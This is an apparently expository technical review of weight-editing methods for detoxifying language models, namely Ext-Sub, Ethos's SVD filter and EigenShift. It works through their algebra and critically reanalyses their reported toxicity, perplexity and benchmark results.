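Ext-Sub's name suggests that it finds out how much of the toxic delta is toxic. The share of $v^-$'s squared length that it counts as general is in fact

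$$\frac{|g|^2}{|v^-|^2} = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

This comes to 80% in the worked example, where $c = 0.6$. It is still 50% for perpendicular rows, which have nothing in common in the usual geometric sense. LoRA rows can be nearly perpendicular just because they had different random starts, so a roughly even split may be very weak evidence about toxicity.

Parallel rows are also a problem. If $c = 1$, the method counts the whole toxic row as general, even if it is ten times as long as the reference row. A toxic fine-tune that mostly strengthened an existing tendency would then leave no remainder to subtract.

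Hu and colleagues justify the subtraction by saying that the undesirable feature overlaps very little with the reference. The algebra doesn't bear this out. The remainder is perpendicular to the halfway direction, but it always points partly *against* the reference, and for perpendicular rows the cosine between them is about −0.71. Since the method subtracts the remainder, this overlap lengthens the row along the reference direction instead of shortening it:

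$$v' \cdot \hat v^+ = |v^+| + \frac{\lambda}{2}|v^-|(1 - c)$$

This is never smaller than $|v^+|$. The property is useful, but it comes from reinforcing the reference and has little to do with isolating toxicity.

Ext-Sub could go wrong on rows that the reference fine-tune barely changed. For example, with $v^+ = (0.01, 0)$ and $v^- = (0, 2)$, Ext-Sub at $\lambda = 1$ produces $(1.01, -1)$. The direction of such a short reference row may be mostly noise, but the component in that direction has grown about a hundredfold. How often this happens in a real module depends on the row lengths, which Hu and colleagues don't report. Capping the enlargement would be an obvious safeguard.

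The choice of rows is also somewhat arbitrary. Applying the same formula to columns, or to the whole matrix as one long vector, would subtract exactly the same half of the toxic delta and change only the pattern in which the reference grows. With the whole matrix, the formula would multiply every row by the same number, so short rows would cause no special trouble.

### The result is still small enough to store

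Hu and colleagues warn that editing full LoRA matrices may produce a high-rank matrix that no longer splits accurately into two thin ones, and that storing it takes more disk space. The identity shows that the problem is mild. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row-length ratios $|v_i^-|/|v_i^+|$. With $B^+A^+$ for the reference delta and $B^-A^-$ for the anti-expert delta, the result is

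$$W' = \begin{bmatrix}\left(I + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}D\right)B^+ & -\tfrac{\lambda}{2}B^-\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A^+ \\ A^-\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying by a diagonal matrix can't raise the rank, so combining two modules of rank $r$ gives a result of rank at most $2r$, which the factors above store exactly. For LLaMA-7B, with $r = 16$ and attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the result may not fit into rank 16 but always fits into rank 32, which takes about 262,000 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million.

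The description above follows the published equations, and the released code could differ in details such as how it handles very short rows. Hu and colleagues provide a script that takes the two modules and a strength, alpha, and writes out a new module. Running it on a pair of their modules from Hugging Face and comparing the output with the formula above would show whether the code matches.

### How much toxicity it removed

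For the toxicity test, Hu and colleagues gave each model 200 instructions, half of them toxic, and scored the responses with Detoxify. The anti-expert on its own gave toxic responses to 49.0% of the instructions. The table shows the results for both references at the best usable strengths, and also for Ext-Sub at the default strength of 1.0.

| Reference | Edit | λ | Anti-expert delta subtracted | Average toxicity score | Toxic responses |
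|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | none | – | 0 | 0.164 | 12.5% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | direct subtraction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.135 | 10.0% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Ext-Sub | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 9.0% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Ext-Sub | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.108 | 6.0% |
| WizardLM | none | – | 0 | 0.207 | 14.5% |
| WizardLM | direct subtraction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.201 | 16.0% |
| WizardLM | Ext-Sub | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.195 | 13.5% |
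| WizardLM | Ext-Sub | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.169 | 10.5% |

*The fourth column follows from the identity: Ext-Sub subtracts λ/2 of the anti-expert delta.*

With Alpaca-GPT4, Ext-Sub at its best strength cut the number of toxic responses from 25 to 12 out of 200, which is probably a real effect. Its lead over direct subtraction, which left 20, is less certain, because a difference of eight responses could plausibly be chance. Hu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the strengths on the same 200 instructions, which makes the best setting of any method look a little better than it is.

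The Alpaca-GPT4 rows fit the identity surprisingly well. Subtracting 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0 of the anti-expert delta removed 5, 7 and 13 toxic responses, or roughly 13 per full delta regardless of method. On this evidence, Ext-Sub's advantage is that it lets you subtract more of the delta, not that it is better at finding the toxicity in it. The WizardLM rows fit less well, since direct subtraction there produced three more toxic responses than no edit.

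The identity also explains why Ext-Sub detoxifies less than direct subtraction at the same $\lambda$, since it subtracts half as much. Hu and colleagues mention this weaker detoxification only as a minor shortcoming. They argue that Ext-Sub can ultimately detoxify more because $\lambda$ can be raised further without the text degenerating, and the table supports this.

### Other models, and truthfulness

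Hu and colleagues repeated the toxicity test on OPT-6.7B, where the toxic share fell from 15.0% to 13.0% with direct subtraction at 0.2 and to 11.5% with Ext-Sub at 0.6. The methods ranked in the same order as on LLaMA-7B. However, the unedited OPT model had a repetition score of 22.1 and both edited models scored about 23, all above the limit of 20 that Hu and colleagues set for LLaMA-7B.

They also tried prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors placed before the prompt in the attention layers and leaves the weight matrices unchanged. At a strength of 0.2, direct subtraction lowered LLaMA-7B's toxic share from 13.5% to 11.0%, and Ext-Sub lowered it to 10.0%. If Ext-Sub acted like half-strength subtraction, it would have lowered the share less than direct subtraction at the same $\lambda$. It lowered the share slightly more, though the gap is only two responses. For LLaMA-13B, they plot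 results over a range of strengths instead of tabulating scores.

Ext-Sub's results on truthfulness are similar, but the gains are smaller. On TruthfulQA with Alpaca-GPT4, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 33.3% to 33.5% with direct subtraction and to 36.0% with Ext-Sub at a setting of 2.0. The share of free answers judged true rose from 31.3% to 32.3% and 34.6%, respectively. With WizardLM, the best setting for Ext-Sub was only 0.6, and direct subtraction scored slightly higher on multiple choice, 32.4% against 32.2%.

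Ext-Sub beat direct subtraction for only some models and tasks on HaluEval, a benchmark in which the model has to prefer a correct text to a hallucinated one. For question answering with Alpaca-GPT4, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.6% with direct subtraction and to 72.2% with Ext-Sub at 2.0. For summaries, direct subtraction was slightly better with both references. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untruthful training data contained few examples of the factual consistency that summaries require. On OPT-6.7B, direct subtraction scored 69.7% on question answering, compared with 64.4% for Ext-Sub.

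The identity also implies that removing two defects in a row should shrink the first one more, because the second removal enlarges the result of the first, including the part already subtracted. If all the rows have equal length and are perpendicular, two removals at $\lambda = 1$ subtract about 0.66 of the first anti-expert delta and 0.5 of the second.

The results mostly lean that way. Removing toxicity first gave the lower average toxicity score with both references, 0.097 against 0.115 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.154 against 0.162 for WizardLM. Removing untruthfulness first gave equal or better scores on every truthfulness measure, usually by 0.2 points or less. The one exception is the share of toxic responses with WizardLM. The differences are tiny, but they suggest that order matters because of a side effect of the formula, which adjusting the strengths could correct.

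### What it cost in other abilities

Hu and colleagues say that their method largely preserves the model's fundamental abilities. Their main text reports no significant loss in next-token accuracy, factual knowledge, reasoning or instruction following, but this comparison uses only the *truthfulness* edits at $\lambda = 1.0$. The appendix reports worse scores for the toxicity edits.

The appendix table marks the modules with icons, but readers can identify the toxicity rows by their strengths. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, only the toxicity edits used a strength of 0.4 for direct subtraction with Alpaca-GPT4 and 1.4 for Ext-Sub with WizardLM.

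| Reference | Toxicity edit | Average | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, 5 examples | School maths, direct | School maths, step by step | Big-Bench-Hard, direct | Big-Bench-Hard, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | none | 25.1 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | direct, 0.4 | 24.5 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 30.6 | 33.4 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Ext-Sub, 1.0 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
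| Alpaca-GPT4 | Ext-Sub, 2.0 | 22.6 | 31.2 | 33.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 25.9 | 32.6 |
| WizardLM | none | 25.0 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| WizardLM | direct, 0.2 | 25.1 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| WizardLM | Ext-Sub, 1.0 | 24.2 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 27.5 | 34.7 |
| WizardLM | Ext-Sub, 1.4 | 23.7 | 30.8 | 32.4 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 26.6 | 34.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent. Big-Bench-Hard tests difficult reasoning. "Direct" in a column heading means that the model answers without writing out its reasoning.*

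At the strength that removed the most toxicity, the average fell by a tenth, to below the untruthful anti-expert's 23.6. Factual knowledge barely changed, and most of the loss came from step-by-step school maths and from Big-Bench-Hard without written reasoning. The maths result rests on ten questions out of 200, so it could be partly due to chance. The Big-Bench-Hard result is harder to dismiss, because with both references, accuracy fell steadily as Ext-Sub's strength increased.

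The averages probably understate the damage, since LLaMA-7B's scores on these tests were already low. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a drop from 32.5% to 31.2% removes about a sixth of the model's margin over chance.

With Alpaca-GPT4, direct subtraction removed five toxic responses and lowered the average by 0.6 points, while Ext-Sub at 2.0 removed thirteen and lowered it by 2.5. If anything, Ext-Sub lost slightly more points per toxic response removed. With WizardLM, direct subtraction fully preserved general skill but didn't reduce the share of toxic responses, so the same comparison can't be made.

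The claim that abilities are largely preserved therefore seems fair for truthfulness edits, whose averages stayed between 24.6 and 25.2 for both references, but it overstates the result for toxicity edits at full strength. Even in the main comparison, Ext-Sub was slightly weak at reasoning and strong at following instructions, roughly as expected from enlarging an instruction fine-tune. The appendix has no instruction-following scores for the toxicity edits, so some of the lost reasoning might come with better instruction following, though not everyone would want that trade.

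### An outside test on a newer model

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) used Ext-Sub as a baseline for their own method of making a model forget. They tried to make LLaMA3-8B-Instruct lose its toxicity, its coding ability and its ability to recognise people's names in text. Another baseline subtracts a delta trained on the unwanted material. They call this direct subtraction, but as described it uses no reference delta, so it is negation in the sense used here.

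| Measure | Unedited | Negation | Ext-Sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rate on challenging prompts (%) ↓ | 36.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 ↓ | 7.21 | 10.41 | 7.86 |
| Coding problems solved (%) ↓ | 69.3 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Maths problems solved (%) ↑ | 74.4 | 65.2 | 55.3 |
| Recognising people (F1) ↓ | 0.537 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| Recognising four other entity types (average F1) ↑ | 0.464 | 0.228 | 0.231 |

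*Arrows show which direction is better. F1 combines precision and recall; 1 is perfect.*

Ext-Sub reduced toxicity about as much as negation did (the percentages fit a test set of 104 prompts, which would make the gap one prompt) and raised perplexity by much less. But Gao and colleagues found that just adding a reference delta, without any extraction, limited the rise in perplexity on OPT by a similar amount. Xie and colleagues' comparison changes both the reference delta and the extraction, so it doesn't show which one kept perplexity down.

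In the coding test, Ext-Sub removed less coding ability than negation and lost more maths ability, 19 percentage points against 9, even though the material to be retained was a set of maths problems. If that material served as Ext-Sub's reference, enlarging it evidently didn't protect maths. Adding too much of a narrow maths fine-tune could conceivably make a capable model worse at maths, but this is a guess, because Xie and colleagues don't report the strength they used. In the name-recognition test, both methods roughly halved the scores they were supposed to preserve.

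Xie and colleagues describe Ext-Sub as "unstable across all our tasks" and blame the assumption that adding two opposing modules captures general knowledge. Their description of the method is loose, however. They write that it defines general capability as the sum of the two modules and subtracts this sum from the anti-expert. Taken literally, that gives

$$v^- - (v^+ + v^-) = -v^+$$

and the unwanted material drops out entirely. An edit like this would just strengthen the reference, and strengthening a maths fine-tune is unlikely to cut coding from 69.3% to 6.6%. They probably ran something closer to the published algorithm, but their results are a less reliable verdict on Ext-Sub than they would be with a full account of the implementation.

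They also measured how much the deltas from the retained and unwanted material overlap, which bears on whether there is anything to extract. For each layer, they compared the eight strongest output directions of each delta and found an average similarity of 0.04 to 0.05. They give the scale as 0 to 1, but with eight directions their formula can't exceed about 0.35, even for identical deltas. The overlap is still low relative to that maximum.

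That measurement concerns the directions in which a delta changes the layer's output, while Ext-Sub compares rows, which describe how the delta responds to the layer's input. Two deltas could differ in one respect and agree in the other. Computing the cosine between matching rows would be a more direct check and would take only minutes with Hu and colleagues' released modules. If most of the cosines are close to zero, the "general" half of each toxic row comes from the formula and is not evidence of shared skill.

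## Filtering the toxic delta in the model's singular-vector basis

Ext-Sub splits the toxic delta using only the two fine-tunes. Ethos, the method of Gao and colleagues, also uses the weights of the model it edits. It expresses the toxic delta in coordinates taken from those weights and subtracts only the large entries. The idea is that small entries hold general knowledge and large ones hold toxicity.

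Ethos made OPT models much less toxic with almost no rise in perplexity. But nearly all of the protection against higher perplexity comes from adding the reference delta, a step that direct subtraction also includes. The filter seems to reduce toxicity a little, though it is unclear why.

### Singular value decomposition

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of simple components, each with an input direction $v_k$, an output direction $u_k$ and a size $s_k$, its singular value. To multiply by the matrix, measure how far the input $x$ points along each $v_k$, scale that number by $s_k$, and add up that much of each $u_k$:

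$$Wx = \sum_k s_k\,(v_k \cdot x)\,u_k$$

The input directions are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. Every matrix has a decomposition like this, written $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the output directions, the columns of $V$ are the input directions, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values.

For example,

$$\begin{bmatrix}1.8 & -0.8\\ 2.4 & 0.6\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

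The input $(1, 0)$ comes out as $(1.8, 2.4)$, three times as long. The input $(0, 1)$ comes out as $(-0.8, 0.6)$, with its length unchanged. The two outputs are perpendicular.

Ethos keeps every direction in $U$ and $V$ and applies its cut-off to the toxic delta, without using the model's singular values. This differs from SVD compression, where engineers often shrink a matrix by dropping the components with small singular values.

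### The Ethos algorithm

Gao and colleagues call the reference delta the auxiliary task vector. The procedure runs separately on each adapted weight matrix.

1. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on the reference text and add the resulting delta, which gives $W' = W + \Delta W^+$.
2. Decompose the new matrix as $W' = U\Sigma V^\top$.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the *original* model on toxic text, and express the toxic delta $\Delta W$ in the new basis: $$S = U^\top \Delta W\, V$$
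4. Set to zero every entry of $S$ whose absolute value is below 0.03 of the largest. Call the result $\tilde S$.
5. Convert back to ordinary weights: $\Delta\tilde W = U\tilde S V^\top$.
6. Subtract, which gives $W' - \lambda\,\Delta\tilde W$.

Without step 4, step 5 would return exactly $\Delta W$, because $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect the coordinates. The procedure would then be direct subtraction, which Gao and colleagues call Ethos-uf, for "unfiltered".

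The matrix $S$ is easy to misread. The paper calls its entries singular values and gives them a single index, as if $S$ were diagonal like $\Sigma$. It would be diagonal only if the toxic delta had the same singular vectors as the model, which it generally doesn't. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = u_i^\top \Delta W\, v_j$$

and it measures how strongly the toxic delta connects input direction $v_j$ to output direction $u_i$. A diagonal entry strengthens or weakens a component that the model already has. An off-diagonal entry creates a connection between the input side of one component and the output side of another.

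An OPT-1.3B query matrix is 2,048 by 2,048, so $S$ has about 4.2 million entries, only 2,048 of them on the diagonal. Keeping only the diagonal would discard most of the delta. Gao and colleagues say that the threshold controls the off-diagonal values, which suggests that the filter applies to every entry.

### A worked example

Let $W'$ be the matrix decomposed above, so that $V$ is the identity, and let the toxic delta be

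$$\Delta W = \begin{bmatrix}0.004 & -0.8\\ 0.022 & 0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

In the model's basis it becomes

$$S = U^\top \Delta W\, V = \begin{bmatrix}0.02 & 0\\ 0.01 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

The largest entry is 1, so the threshold is 0.03. The filter removes 0.02 and 0.01, and converting back gives

$$\Delta\tilde W = \begin{bmatrix}0 & -0.8\\ 0 & 0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

This is the second component of $W'$. Toxic training mainly strengthened that component. Subtracting the filtered delta at $\lambda = 0.6$ reduces its singular value from 1 to 0.4, and the first component does not change.

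Thresholding $\Delta W$ directly would have given the same answer here, since 0.004 and 0.022 are already small. The change of basis matters when $V$ is also a rotation. If $V$ equaled $U$, the same $S$ would come from a delta with entries of about 0.64, −0.48, −0.47 and 0.38. None of these entries looks negligible, and the two small parts appear only in the model's basis.

The filter's effect can be small. In this example, direct subtraction would change the first column of $W'$ from $(1.8, 2.4)$ to about $(1.798, 2.387)$, a difference of roughly half a percent.

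### The threshold and the cost

To choose the threshold, Gao and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09 on GPT2-124M, OPT-125M and GPT-Neo-125M. They say that 0.03 gave the best trade-off but don't report scores for the other values. They suggest that choosing a separate threshold for each layer could work better.

Ethos takes little compute. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B took about two GPU hours, and each smaller model took less than 15 GPU minutes. The edit needs no further training.

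One small disadvantage is that the filtered delta may no longer fit into a LoRA module. Zeroing entries can raise a matrix's rank, as in

$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.01\end{bmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0\end{bmatrix}$$

where a rank-one matrix becomes rank two. This doesn't matter for a permanent edit, because the edited model is the same size as the original. It does matter to anyone who wants a small module that they can attach and remove, which Ext-Sub can provide.

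### Why size may not indicate toxicity

Gao and colleagues use size as the criterion because a pre-trained model already has general knowledge, so further training on similar material should change its weights little. Learning toxic text is an unseen task and should change them a lot. They describe the resulting rule as a conjecture.

However, toxic text isn't really new to OPT-1.3B, which already produced it before fine-tuning. If familiar material produces small entries, some of the toxicity learned in pre-training should too, and the filter would leave it in place.

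Unfamiliar but harmless material causes the opposite problem. The instruction format was new to Llama2-7B, so it may well account for some of the largest entries in $S$ after training on toxic instruction pairs.

The reference delta is meant to handle this, but it can't do so through the filter. Toxic training starts from the original model, so the toxic delta contains the full format change, whatever the reference run learned. Writing the delta in the basis of $W'$ changes its coordinates but not its contents. If the toxic delta is $s + t$, as before, and the shared part $s$ is large, $s$ passes through the filter along with $t$, and Ethos subtracts $\lambda s$ just as direct subtraction does. The model keeps the format only because the reference delta had already added a full copy of $s$.

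Starting toxic training from the reference model, as Zhang and colleagues did with Alpaca-LoRA, would suit the premise better because the format would no longer be new. One could also compute $S$ for the reference delta and drop the entries that are large in both deltas. That would use the reference to identify shared skill, which Ethos never does directly.

To support the premise, Gao and colleagues plot the entries of $S$ for the query matrices in layers 1, 12 and 24 of OPT-1.3B. Most are close to zero and a few are large. This pattern could reflect a small set of toxic components standing out from a general background, but random numbers would look somewhat similar. If a matrix of this size were filled with independent normal random numbers, its largest entry would be about five standard deviations from zero. The 3% threshold would remove roughly an eighth of the entries from such a matrix,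 but only about 0.1% of its squared length. Gao and colleagues don't report what share of the real toxic delta their filter removes, which would be much more informative than the plot.

A small entry can also have a large effect. For an input $x$, the entry $S_{ij}$ changes the output by $S_{ij}(v_j \cdot x)$, so its importance depends on how strongly typical inputs point along $v_j$. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a similar criterion for cleaning up a finished unlearning update. It reduces the components that most disturb the model's internal activations on text the model should handle as before, regardless of their size in the weights.

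### What orthogonality does and doesn't guarantee

Gao and colleagues say that two matrices encode "orthogonal knowledge" if $W_1^\top W_2 = 0$. For any input, the two outputs are then perpendicular:

$$(W_1x)\cdot(W_2x) = x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, x = 0$$

Any two components from the same SVD satisfy this condition, so removing one from a matrix doesn't change what the others contribute to the matrix's output. This makes it easier to keep track of each component's contribution.

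Perpendicular components don't necessarily hold separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose one component writes to the first coordinate of the output and another to the second. If a neuron in the next layer adds the two coordinates, removing either component changes what that neuron does. Non-linear steps between layers mix perpendicular signals further.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) cites earlier interpretability work for the claim that language models superpose several features in one subspace instead of giving each its own perpendicular direction. If so, one singular vector may serve both insults and ordinary emphasis. In that paper's tests, orthogonal projection was still more stable than a plain difference of averages on every model, but the projection removes what the unwanted text shares with the retained text's activations. In Ethos, the directions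 are perpendicular only to each other, and the method doesn't link any of them to skills worth keeping.

Ethos could edit two models differently even if they behave identically, because their weight matrices can have different singular vectors. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so doubling all of one head's query parameters and halving its key parameters leaves the model's output unchanged. But this rescaling generally changes the query matrix's singular vectors, and therefore which entries fall below the threshold.

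The filter could still work, because singular vectors might line up with useful distinctions in practice even though the mathematics doesn't require it. The experimental results would have to show that they do.

### Results on toxicity

Gao and colleagues tested Ethos on three OPT models at $\lambda = 0.6$. The table shows the toxicity ratios converted to counts out of 200 generated texts.

| Model | Edit | Toxic texts (of 200) | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
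|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | none | 49 | 0.287 | 23.703 |
| OPT-125M | negation | 15 | 0.107 | 25.730 |
| OPT-125M | direct subtraction | 5 | 0.032 | 23.628 |
| OPT-125M | Ethos | 1 | 0.015 | 23.589 |
| OPT-350M | none | 37 | 0.225 | 18.562 |
| OPT-350M | negation | 8 | 0.053 | 20.257 |
| OPT-350M | direct subtraction | 11 | 0.081 | 18.312 |
| OPT-350M | Ethos | 6 | 0.042 | 18.299 |
| OPT-1.3B | none | 31 | 0.222 | 12.516 |
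| OPT-1.3B | negation | 2 | 0.037 | 16.649 |
| OPT-1.3B | direct subtraction | 2 | 0.020 | 12.675 |
| OPT-1.3B | Ethos | 0 | 0.014 | 12.589 |

Ethos has the lowest toxicity and perplexity of the three edits at every model size. On OPT-1.3B, Gao and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.8 and found that Ethos had lower perplexity than direct subtraction at the higher values.

These tables have no row for the reference delta alone. Fine-tuning on comments rated 0.0 for toxicity probably makes a model less toxic by itself, so some of the toxicity reduction attributed to subtraction in both methods may come from this fine-tuning instead.

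The Alpaca-7B experiment does include that row, because Alpaca-7B is Llama2-7B plus the reference delta. Half of the 200 test instructions were toxic.

| Edit | λ | Toxic responses (of 200) | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference delta only) | – | 21 | 0.156 | 5.265 |
| direct subtraction | 0.5 | 12 | 0.097 | 5.259 |
| Ethos | 0.5 | 10 | 0.087 | 5.258 |
| direct subtraction | 1.0 | 12 | 0.107 | 5.273 |
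| Ethos | 1.0 | 11 | 0.094 | 5.269 |

Here the reduction clearly comes from subtracting the toxic delta. Half strength was enough, and doubling it made the average score slightly worse for both methods.

Gao and colleagues also ran five benchmarks covering world knowledge, complex instructions, reading comprehension with arithmetic, programming and causal reasoning. They show the scores in a bar chart and describe both edited models as comparable to Llama2-7B and Alpaca-7B.

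Two sample responses illustrate the change. When asked to describe a politician in a derogatory way, Alpaca called him smug and arrogant, while the edited model declined. When asked for the journalist Matt Taibbi's opinion of "the hooligans", Alpaca gave a definite (possibly invented) answer. The edited model introduced Taibbi, then wrote that his opinion might depend on context and that he might see hooligans as people who challenge the status quo. The toxicity score fell from 0.1043 to 0.0007, but the new answer is vaguer and no more informative.

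### Bias and memorisation

For the bias experiments, Gao and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, one more stereotypical than the other. If one sentence says that women can't drive and the other says that men can't, adding one delta and subtracting the other should leave only the contrast between "women" and "men".

They edited three sizes of GPT-2 at $\lambda = 2$ and tested them for stereotypes about gender, race and religion. For GPT2-1.5B, the combined score for low bias and good language changed as follows.

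| Attribute | No edit | Negation | Direct subtraction | Ethos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.09 | 66.48 | 66.24 | 67.94 |
| Race | 69.47 | 73.35 | 73.72 | 71.64 |
| Religion | 65.48 | 71.10 | 72.07 | 73.25 |

*Higher is better; the maximum is 100.*

The language half of this test is the best evidence that the filter preserves language skill. It measures how often a model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one, and Ethos scored 0.05 to 1.83 points higher than direct subtraction in all nine combinations of model and attribute. But any smaller subtraction tends to preserve more, and Gao and colleagues don't compare Ethos with direct subtraction at a slightly lower strength.

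Ethos also had mixed results against two established debiasing methods on GPT2-124M. It had the best combined score for race and religion, but its gender score of 66.81 was lower than both competitors' scores and the unedited model's 68.74.

The filter alone had almost no effect in the memorisation experiment, which tried to stop GPT-Neo from reciting passages of its training data. The experiment used no reference delta, so Ethos differed from negation only by the filter. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of passages that GPT-Neo-1.3B completed word for word fell from 44.7% to 19.8% with negation and 20.8% with Ethos. Perplexity was 11.440 with negation and 11.430 with Ethos. For the 125M model, both methods gave the same extraction rate, and Ethos had very slightly higher perplexity.

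### How much the filter contributes

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, says Ethos reduces damage to the model by separating undesired from general knowledge and subtracting only the harmful components. Gao and colleagues present it the same way, but in their results most of the benefit comes from a different step.

On OPT-1.3B, Ethos's perplexity is 4.060 points lower than negation's. Direct subtraction, which has no filter, lowers perplexity by 3.974 points relative to negation, so about 98% of the reduction comes from adding the reference delta. The share is also about 98% for OPT-125M and about 99% for OPT-350M.

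The filter's effect on toxicity is clearer. The filter roughly halved the average toxicity score on the two smaller OPT models and cut it by 30% on OPT-1.3B and around 10% on Alpaca-7B. The differences in the number of toxic texts are small (at most five out of 200) and come from a single training run, but they all favour the filter.

This result is slightly odd because the filter only shrinks what Ethos subtracts, and subtracting less of a toxic delta should leave more toxicity. Perhaps the small entries overlap with what the reference run learned from clean comments, so leaving them in the model preserves some politeness. When Gao and colleagues left out the reference delta, there was no such politeness to preserve, and the filter made toxicity slightly worse. That fits this explanation, but three toxic texts against two is weak evidence.

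They ran that ablation to show why the reference delta matters. Without the reference delta, Ethos on OPT-1.3B had a toxicity ratio of 1.5% and a perplexity of 16.603, close to the results for negation. In their view, the reference delta aligns the model's singular vectors with the toxic delta, which reduces projection errors and lets the filter separate general knowledge from undesired knowledge.

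The ablation can't show this because it removes two uses of the reference delta at once. Ethos uses the delta to change the filter's basis and also includes it in the final model. Grouping the perplexity results by these two choices shows which experiments are missing.

| | Reference delta not in the final model | Reference delta in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 16.649 (negation) | 12.675 (direct subtraction) |
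| Filter, original model's basis | 16.603 | – |
| Filter, reference model's basis | – | 12.589 (Ethos) |

*Perplexity of OPT-1.3B at λ = 0.6. A dash marks a combination that Gao and colleagues don't report.*

Adding the reference delta explains almost everything in the table so far, without alignment playing a role. Moving from left to right lowers perplexity by about 4 points with or without a filter, while moving down lowers it by less than 0.1. If alignment mattered, the lower left cell should be well below 16.6, or the empty cell on the right should be well above 12.589. Filling in both cells would take no training, since the deltas already exist.

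The reference to projection errors is also puzzling, because $U$ and $V$ are complete bases and the projection loses nothing. The only error comes from the entries that the filter deliberately deletes, though alignment could still affect which entries those are. A useful control would delete randomly chosen entries of $S$ with the same total size as the ones the filter removes. If that detoxified the model just as well, the singular-vector basis wouldn't be helping.

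### Scoring directions with toxic and clean text

*Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also uses SVD to find toxic directions, but without any fine-tuning. Its method, EigenShift, works on the model's output layer, the matrix that turns the final hidden state (the vector the model has computed for the current position) into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-7B, this matrix is 32,000 by 4,096, so it has 4,096 singular vectors on the input side.

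The method generates text from prompts known to elicit toxicity and uses a classifier to mark the toxic tokens. It then collects the hidden states $h$ from which the model produced toxic tokens, and compares them with hidden states from non-toxic text. Each input direction $v_i$ gets a score:

$$c_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{toxic}}[v_i \cdot h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{non-toxic}}[v_i \cdot h]$$

EigenShift selects the $k$ highest-scoring directions and multiplies their singular values by a factor $\alpha$ below 1, leaving the directions unchanged.

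Comparing toxic with clean text, which the Ethos filter does not do, is a more direct criterion than the size of a weight change. A direction that both kinds of text activate equally scores near zero, however important it is.

However, the ranking as published has a flaw. SVD doesn't determine the signs of its vectors, because replacing $u_i$ and $v_i$ with $-u_i$ and $-v_i$ gives the same matrix. This swap also flips the sign of $c_i$, which could move a direction from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The set of "toxic" directions may then depend partly on the software that computed the SVD. Ranking by the absolute value of $c_i$ would solve this, and the released code may already do so.

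### What EigenShift removed

Shaik and colleagues compared EigenShift with several methods that damp individual neurons. The strongest was Aura, which damps each neuron according to how well it distinguishes toxic from clean text. Two cruder methods removed nearly all toxicity but raised LLaMA-2's perplexity from 6.23 to over 700 in one case and over 43,000 in the other.

| Model | Toxic outputs, no edit (%) | EigenShift (%) | Aura (%) | Perplexity, no edit | EigenShift | Aura |
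|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 11.13 | 4.71 | 3.59 | 6.23 | 9.84 | 19.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89 | 4.65 | 6.75 | 6.26 | 9.89 | 8.26 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80 | 8.01 | 8.10 | 22.14 | 21.97 | 20.64 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 6.80 | 6.90 | 7.66 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74 | 3.24 | 2.91 | 8.99 | 9.33 | 10.29 |

The method worked well on MPT and Falcon, cutting toxicity by at least two thirds while raising perplexity by less than 4%. On LLaMA-2 and Mistral, perplexity rose by 58%, a larger relative increase than negation caused on OPT-1.3B. The method barely worked on GPT-2 XL.

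Shaik and colleagues combine the two measures into a single score, the harmonic mean of the fractional toxicity reduction and $1/(1 + |P|)$, where $P$ is the fractional change in perplexity. EigenShift scores higher than Aura on every model except MPT, and that exception seems to be an arithmetic error. The table lists a 99.75% reduction for Aura, but going from 11.13% to 2.83% is a reduction of about 75%. With that figure, Aura scores 81%, below EigenShift's 88%. The score penalizes lost fluency only lightly, though, since a model whose perplexity doubles still gets 0.5 on the perplexity term.

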